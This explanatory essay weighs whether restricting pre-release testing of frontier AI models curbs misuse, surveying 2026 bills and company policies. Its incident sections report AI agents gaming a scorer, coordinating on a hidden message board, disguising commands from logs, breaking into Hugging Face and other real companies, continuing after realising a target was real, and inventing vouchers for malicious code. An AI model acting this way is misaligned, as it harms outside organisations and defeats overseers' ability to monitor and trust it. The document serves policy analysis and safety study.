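# Whether restricting pre-release testing of frontier AI models reduces misuse or shifts it to less-guarded actors

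## Pre-release testing and the ways it can be restricted

Pre-release testing measures what an AI model can and will do before customers or the public can use it. Developers do most of this work themselves, and hired specialists and government bodies do the rest. It matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, because a new ability to break into computer networks or help with a biological weapon will probably appear in them first. US federal law does not require this testing. Congress had not passed any federal AI law when The Straits Times published *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* in October 2026. The large companies test anyway. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi thinks it would be insane not to, and that it would now also be insane to go without third-party testing.

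Much of this testing is meant to prevent misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. But testing can also lead to test accidents, in which a model harms outsiders during a test without anyone intending it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts accidents at three developers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where other developers share AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which Claude reached the internet from an outside tester's environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Meta acknowledged that a misconfigured test had given one of its models an internet connection, and that the model had then hacked another company.

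Legislators, scientists and developers responded by proposing limits on the testing, internal use or release of new models. People often treat these limits as the same, though a rule on one activity may not affect the others. A rule that prevents accidents during testing may also do nothing to reduce misuse. Whether a limit reduces total misuse, or only moves it to people whose models have weaker protections, depends a good deal on which activity it covers and when it applies between training and release.

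### From training to release

Anthropic's next model is a useful example because the company has announced rules for several stages of its development. The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic has postponed this stage by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. During pretraining, only a limited group of engineers can access the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A freshly pretrained model has no guardrails, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. It will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one, so protecting outsiders depends on ordinary security (locks on the computers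 and controls on who can copy the weights).

The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers commonly keep a second version, called "helpful-only", that follows instructions but lacks the refusals, and many of the later tests use this version.

Employees usually start working with a new model well before outsiders can. They use it to write code, run experiments, and act as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Its refusals are normally on, but it may have access to internal code and machines that customers' copies don't. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed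 much of the gain to help from AI, according to WSOC-TV. An unreleased model can therefore affect later models before any customer uses it.

For this reason, Anthropic has adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Alignment work (making a model behave as people intend), security and other safety work are exempt, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains. The company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

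Capability tests overlap with all of this. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of Claude to find out what damage it could do, and that most major developers have similar teams. Their central task is elicitation, which means getting a model to do the most it can in a test. A model that refuses a request worded one way may still be able to do the task, so testers tend to lower the guardrails. They may use the helpful-only version, give it tools such as a browser and a command line, allow it many attempts, or give it a little extra training on the task (fine-tuning). As a result, a model is often least guarded when skilled people are pushing its abilities furthest. Protection then has to come from a sandbox with no route to other networks, from logs, and from someone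 watching. If the sandbox has a gap, little else prevents the model from reaching other people's computers.

Outside testers come next, though some start earlier. They range from contractors who connect remotely to a version of the model with some filters switched off, to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. METR's review was closer to the embedded end, as Anthropic opened its data to the researchers and let them interview staff. TheZvi doubts that any developer has yet delivered the full access it promised, since even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect.

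A developer may then give access to trusted partners, customers it has chosen and whose identity it knows. It can relax some filters for them, because defenders need help with much the same tasks as attackers. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told CBS News that a model that can help make a biological weapon can usually also help make vaccines.

At the last stage, public release, anyone with an account can use the model, and all the guardrails that the developer means to rely on are active. A model can take months to reach this stage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and the company is now delaying general release of some newer models until its filters for detecting misuse improve, Tech Trenches reported. All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights private. The developer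 of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, including by training away its refusals. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the download.

### What a restriction can limit

Some restrictions change only the conditions of a test. They might require a sealed network, a person who can stop the run, or a record of every command. The call for air-gapped testing, on machines with no physical link to any outside network, is one example. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes a looser example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. These rules are meant to prevent accidents and loss of control. They affect misuse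 only indirectly, for instance if isolation makes a test less informative and the developer then misjudges the model it is about to sell.

Other rules determine who may test. The most detailed recent proposal is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), which sets out "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* names five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The law would cover frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Government agencies, or third parties with a government licence, would have to test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have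 to admit embedded evaluators, on the pattern of bank supervision, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A licence requirement of this kind would allow some outsiders to test and exclude others. The outline leaves open whether independent researchers without a licence would have less access than they have now or the same.

By then, Anthropic had put a narrower version before Congress. Its draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, became public on 16 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and undergo regular review by outside evaluators on a Commerce Department register. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that developers could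 pay the evaluators, provided the pay did not depend on the findings.

The November outline also includes rules on timing, which go beyond anything in the October draft. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, whereas most current practice centres on release. Amodei also proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, Diario TI reports. The wait is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks current models cannot yet do this but may soon be able to. His company's own 14-day period is much shorter than the one he recommends for the law,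 and Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called even the longer periods "too fast", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. It is hard to say how much a wait of either length would improve safety without knowing what the company does during it.

The strictest restrictions bar anyone from building certain models. Amodei's fifth principle would partly do this by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further and would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that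 matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

Below that line, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains that companies would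 afterwards need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and that each model would need approval before deployment. This authorisation would be a federal charter, and its holders would have to give regulators full access to systems, staff and facilities. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Anthropic's proposals use the same computing threshold but add a financial test. The framework the company published in June 2026, from which the AEGIS draft derives, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A small company, or a group with outside funding and no revenue, could therefore exceed the computing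 threshold and still avoid the duties, which it could not do under the Sanders–Casar definition.

The US government's actions so far have concerned the release of models and access to them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 offers developers a voluntary 30-day government review before a model comes out. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as a process for sharing models with the government ahead of public release. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, The Standard reports. The government has also used export-control restrictions, which led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

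The AEGIS draft seems partly a response to that episode. The government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to act. Business Today reports that no other agency could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes a clear numerical threshold because it leaves the executive less room to punish companies it dislikes, which is the opposite of most safety advocates' reason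 for supporting one.

| Measure | What it would limit | What it would do to testing | Status and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on government review | Release, for 30 days, if the developer agrees | Invites government testing | Voluntary process; order of 2 June 2026 | ExecutiveGov |
| Export-control restrictions on two Anthropic models | Access to the models | No testing rule | Began 12 June 2026; over since 30 June | The News International |
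| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, Obernolte) | Deployment of models that pose catastrophic risk | Requires independent audits | House bill from summer 2026; not law | Scripps News |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Operation without a means of shutdown | Leaves it allowed | House bill from summer 2026; not law | Scripps News |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Building, modification and deployment | Requires inspection; bars fine-tuning during the pause | S. 5493 (23 September 2026) and H.R. 10538 (24 September), both in committee | The Standard |
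| AEGIS Act (Anthropic) | Release or use, by court order | Requires tests and outside review | Private draft, public since 16 October 2026 | Baker Botts |
| Amodei's outline | Training, internal use and release | Requires tests; exempts safety work from the wait | Essay of 30 November 2026; no bill text | Diario TI |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Internal use for capability research | Exempts safety work | Company policy, public since 30 November 2026 | The Straits Times |

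The bills in the table will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be friendlier to them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and he thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. A presidential veto would be harder to overcome, because an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. A binding federal rule on testing or internal use is possible in 2027, but for now companies follow their own policies, a voluntary federal process and the disclosure laws of a few states such as California and New York.

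Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November outline conflict on several points, including those state laws. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while under the outline federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. The draft would also prevent agencies from stopping internal use on their own authority, a power the outline would give regulators. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October, although weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November, Common Dreams reported, he was criticizing Anthropic because the draft was the only federal bill it had supported and did few of the things its chief executive was now asking for. Amodei's outline is the more recent statement of what the company wants, but only the draft is written as a bill.

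### A duty to test and a limit on testing

Several of these proposals include a duty to test, which conflicts with any limit on testing. Under such a duty, more people run the least-guarded version of a model, more often, and try harder to bring out its worst abilities. All three of Anthropic's accidents began in third-party evaluators' environments, and a law requiring outside evaluation will create more such environments. A limit on testing reduces the chances for something to escape, but also the chances to learn what the model can do. Lawmakers can ease the conflict by adding isolation rules to the duty, but the most thorough testing will still involve more exposure than limited testing.

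The Sanders–Casar bill relies on testing but could also restrict it. The new department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage, and the bill bans models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, which someone has to test for. The definition of superintelligence also includes systems that a person could *easily modify* to reach the forbidden level, and the natural way to check is to modify one. During the pause, however, nobody may modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, that would stop some of the elicitation on which the bill's own definitions depend, unless the department's rules exempted testers. The bill also gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly, because one who finds a forbidden capability possesses a forbidden system, while one who tests lazily can plead ignorance. The recklessness standard for criminal penalties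 may partly offset this incentive if courts come to regard a failure to test as reckless.

The timing of assessments in Amodei's outline creates a milder form of the problem. No model exists to test when training begins, so an assessment at that point has to rely on the model's predecessors, forecasts and the state of the company's security. An assessment at the start of internal use can include measurements of the model itself, but only if testers have already had access to it, so testing cannot count as internal use. Exempting safety work from the 60 to 90 day wait depends on the same distinction.

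That line is not always easy to draw. If engineers set a new model to work on hard research problems for a week to see whether it can do an AI researcher's job, they are running a capability test. Automated research is one of the four areas in which Anthropic's June framework would make tests compulsory, according to The Decoder. But whatever the model discovers that week also contributes to the next model, because the engineers will still know it after the test ends. Tech Trenches objects that under the 14-day rule the company decides for itself which work is safety work. A regulator or an embedded evaluator could enforce the boundary better than the company can, though the regulator would face the same ambiguous cases.

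These difficulties aside, no measure in the table forbids testing outright. Most restrict release, internal use or both, and the more ambitious ones require more testing than companies now do. Only the Sanders–Casar pause would directly reduce testing, and it would do so as a side effect of halting development. So an objection to banning testing, such as that it would leave developers blind, does not automatically apply to a rule that delays internal use, let alone to one that holds back a release.

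### The two arguments

People who favour restriction hold that powerful models are dangerous before release as well as after it. Every test with the guardrails down could cause an accident, and every additional copy of the weights could be stolen. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already taking weights from US companies. Supporters of restriction also argue that internal use speeds up the arrival of a still more capable model, about which people will know even less, and that tests don't give enough assurance to justify these risks. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. On this view, if nobody can tell in advance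 which model will be harmful, it is safer to build such models later or never, and to let fewer people handle the existing ones in the meantime. Casar argues that the law must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Their opponents answer that a developer cannot guard against an ability it has not measured, and that measuring it takes access to a powerful model. Amodei was already making this case in 2024, when he said in TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* that it is "an empirical question" what the dangers really are, one he thinks requires building and studying powerful systems. Opponents add that a restriction binds only the developers who comply with it, and these tend to have the strongest guardrails. It would leave out less-guarded actors, meaning developers or users whose models have weaker guardrails or none, such as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and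 removed its refusals, or a company in a country without the rule. Such actors may not be far behind. WSOC-TV reported Amodei's estimate that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart from one another, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, opponents argue, restricting careful developers would deprive the world of their knowledge of what is coming, and people who want to do harm would get the capability elsewhere a little later.

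## How testing a model before release can lead to harm

An unreleased model can harm people outside the company that built it if someone steals it, if someone with authorised access misuses it, or if it does damage by itself during a test. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, made an early case for worrying about this. Developers' safety policies then centred on checks before public launch, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. METR thought this made sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers, but argued that a powerful AI model is different because merely possessing it, or using it inside the company, can put the public at risk.

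Testing a model before launch does little to stop a thief from misusing it, because stolen weights do not come with the developer's filters. METR added that theft is harder to guard against after the fact than other risks. A company can end the danger from public or internal use by stopping that use, but once it has trained a model, the weights can be stolen even if it never trains another. Employees might also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons before anyone has tested it. AI agents inside the company might pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside machines. METR compared these risks to those of research on dangerous pathogens, where strict precautions begin long before anyone uses the results.

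METR still wanted more testing, and wanted it earlier. It said pre-release tests were probably necessary and asked developers to check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted better protection of model weights, closer monitoring and more disclosure, and it urged developers not to build models that their safeguards could not handle. METR said little about the danger of the tests themselves, which have since caused most of the documented damage from unreleased models.

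### The Hugging Face breach

The largest accident was OpenAI's in July 2026. It happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI said in August that it had run the test without its usual filters. Each agent's sandbox was supposed to have no internet connection, but all the agents could install software from a shared internal server.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs an incident in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. Some of those agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages on a shared server. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them went on to take part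 in an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could probably have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

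By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also gained the equivalent of administrator control over one connected cluster of machines and exploited one other outside service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, each an individual action. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

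Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. In May, agents in training had already left notes for one another on the shared server and reached the internet through it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by a different route. Those in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the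 breach. A rule requiring staff to halt a test after such an alarm might well have prevented the breach.

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Neither a restriction on release nor a testing rule limited to models meant for release would have applied to it.

Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had unusually close access to the evidence, including six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 worth of free model access. Even so, they examined only part of what happened, and they had to rely on AI tools that often made mistakes to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, although they say that any removal important to their conclusions is explicitly noted. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had disguised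 some of the commands they ran. The disguises were all small, but they mean that supervisors can't fully rely on logs to find out what a model did.

### Accidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. All six involved Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the set-up, the machines had an internet connection even though Claude had been told in its prompt that they had none.

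In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose web address matched the name of the test's fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped on its own when it realised that the company was not part of the exercise.

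The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing until it contacted them. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend. The models had their normal safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that come with public versions, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the attacks. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its product safeguards. Both companies have an interest in making these claims, but if they are right, the danger came from the test conditions, and an ordinary customer could not easily have reproduced it.

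Meta has disclosed much less about its own accident, which it confirmed on 5 August. It did not name the organisation that its model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had left the connection open. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a source who said the model also changed the other company's internal systems. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) responded with a letter questioning Meta's sandboxing, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced guardrails. Google later disclosed a test incident too.

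These cases are not fully independent. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) pointed out that Irregular was the tester for both Anthropic and Meta. It also lists an OpenAI case involving Irregular. If OpenAI's account is right, that case cannot be the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own research environment. One contractor's set-up may therefore explain several developers' accidents. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox.

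The accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, began differently, in a hacking exercise for which AISI had deliberately turned internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. It usually did this in cyber tests, to see what a capable attacker could achieve. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that AISI ran the exercise 122 times in July with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused.

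AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour had started, and the team stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert, with no technical barrier in place if they had missed it. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. Willison called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

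OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all describe agents that could not finish a task as the testers intended and then looked elsewhere for a way to do it. Some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible by mistake. Claude could not reach its fictional target in five of Anthropic's six runs. AISI's prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Checking beforehand that a task can be solved might prevent a fair number of accidents, and AISI is adding such checks. However, testers may struggle to find the time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some now get days with a new model, when they used to get weeks.

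### Why the rates are hard to compare

The testers published different kinds of counts. The shares in the table are simple divisions of their figures.

| Test | What went wrong | Out of | Share | Internet access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | About 700 agents joined one attack | Tens of thousands of agents | At most 3.5%, taking "tens of thousands" as at least 20,000 | Off by design; agents broke through | Wijk and colleagues |
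| Anthropic, review of July 2026 | 6 runs led to 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 0.004%, or about 1 run in 23,500 | Off by design, on by mistake | Anthropic |
| AISI, July 2026 | 10 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 8.2% of runs | On by design | AISI |
| Meta, disclosed August 2026 | 1 incident | No published figure | Unknown | Off by design, on by mistake | Mann |

At face value, the figures make a run at AISI about 1,900 times as likely to go wrong as one at Anthropic. Differences between the models can't explain a gap that large, since Mythos 5 appears in both sets. Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted only the six runs in which Claude got into somebody's systems. AISI counted every action outside the permitted scope, including failed ones, and its total might well be zero by Anthropic's standard. Anthropic's total would have been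 the same or higher if it had also counted failed attempts.

The denominators differ even more. Every AISI run had an open internet connection and a difficult hacking task. Anthropic counts 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", which might include any test with some conceivable path to the outside. Anthropic does not say how many of these runs had the fault that caused the trouble. If 1,000 did, to take an arbitrary number, the rate among them would be 0.6%, about 140 times the headline figure.

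AISI's totals also combine models with very different results. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, so a single early run may have led to such actions in several later ones. A standard margin of error would be misleading here because it assumes that the runs were independent.

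The same problem is much worse at OpenAI, where about 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. They joined because they were coordinating, and 700 cooperating agents are closer to one incident than to 700. The share that joined measures how far a plan spread once some agents had it, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how often a week of testing will produce such a plan.

Accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe models breaking into about six outside organisations in total, or slightly fewer if any of the unnamed ones are the same. That number is small compared with more than 160,000 test runs. But two of the victims had noticed nothing, and Anthropic did not find its earliest case for months, so nobody can be confident that the list is complete.

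### What the accidents imply about misuse

All of these were accidents in which models acted on real systems while doing legitimate hacking tests. They are good evidence for making tests safer by isolating them, monitoring them or clearly stating what is off limits. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, which made sense as a safety measure. But the accidents are not evidence that outsiders have misused a model under test, so they don't support limiting testing as a way to reduce cybercrime.

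These incidents do bear indirectly on misuse, because they suggest what a thief could do with an unguarded copy of a model. Claude got into real companies with basic, well-known methods. OpenAI warned that attackers may come to use large groups of cooperating agents like the ones it lost control of. This makes the theft of a frontier model look more serious than it did in 2025, though no more likely.

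### Theft and access through testers

The most detailed warning about outside testers came in May 2026 from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and concluded that the security risks of giving testers access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Google supported the project and, as a developer, has a stake in how much access testers get.

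How much a tester could steal or leak depends on the depth of access. At the shallowest level, testers send the model questions and see only its answers. At an intermediate level, they may see some of its internal workings or fine-tune it. At the deepest level, they have the weights, training data and design documents. Deeper access allows a better assessment but gives an intruder more to steal. Testers at the shallowest level cannot steal the model itself, although somebody could train an imitation on many of its answers, a practice called distillation.

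Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, mostly describe routes an attacker could take rather than events that have happened. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that not all their examples involve testers. The closest example to a real loss through outside access is from February 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, but Meta could not get the copies back, whether or not the leak was deliberate.

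The paper's other examples are less relevant to pre-release testing. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing infrastructure, but he was an insider and the charges did not concern a model's weights. OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which would have used a service already open to customers. In the paper's example of criminals using a developer's model, an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations, the criminal used Claude Code, a product already on the market. None of the examples involved an attack on a victim using a model accessed through a tester.

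In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day Anthropic announced that it would give the model to a limited group of companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, adds that they used information from an earlier leak at another company to help find the model. They kept using it for at least two weeks, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

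The incident clearly shows a failure to control a tester's access, but it is doubtful that it counts as misuse. An anonymous source said the group did nothing harmful, and provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence of the access itself. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment. The group apparently did not obtain the weights either, so Anthropic could in principle have cut off its access. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable once thousands of people at about 40 companies could probably use the model. He told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His claim about China is a guess, but his concern about the number of people with access is reasonable. It applies mostly to trusted partners, who greatly outnumber safety testers.

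There is even less evidence that anyone has stolen weights from a frontier developer. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, but it does not report that the hacker took a model. AI Frontiers also reports that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 xAI models in July 2025, but neither incident involved a safety test.

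It is uncertain how well developers could resist a determined thief. The research organisation RAND rates the security of model weights on a five-level scale, whose top level is meant to withstand the most capable states. Google put its Gemini 2.5 model at level 2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, places frontier developers at roughly level 3, which is enough to hinder criminal gangs and insiders but not a well-resourced state. An outsider's estimate deserves less weight than a developer's own statement, and Google's was lower. At either level, a well-resourced state could steal a model, and it would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

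The lack of a known theft is therefore weak reassurance, and so is the lack of known misuse by employees. METR gave no actual example of such misuse and the 2026 incident reports contain none, but a company might not detect it or might not publish it. Still, the known cases don't support the idea that safety testers are a major source of misuse. Limiting testing would lower the risk of theft where testers hold weights or credentials that someone could take. It would not protect the copies on the developer's own machines, which exist as soon as the company trains the model. Only better security, or a decision not to train the model, can prevent their theft.

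## Why measuring dangerous capabilities requires access to the model

The argument for testing models before release has four steps. A developer needs to know what its model can do before it can choose guardrails or decide on release. Nobody can predict this well enough from the model's size, the computing power used to train it or the abilities of earlier models. Testers therefore have to measure it with the guardrails lowered, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. The results also have to change what somebody does, or the tests would add risk without any benefit. This last step is the weakest, since developers have released models despite bad results.

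### What a developer needs to know

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of test. A pre-mitigation test uses a version of the model that refuses nothing, and estimates the harm someone could do after bypassing every guardrail. A post-mitigation test uses the version customers will get, and estimates the harm someone could do with the guardrails in place. Together, the two results give four cases.

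| Result without guardrails | Result with guardrails | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Release is probably safe, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but the guardrails need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Offer the model only through its own servers, and protect the weights from theft |
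| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Hold the model back until the guardrails improve |

A developer that tested only the customer version would see the model refuse dangerous requests. The developer would not know whether the model lacked dangerous capabilities, and so was safe to publish with open weights, or had them and was worth stealing.

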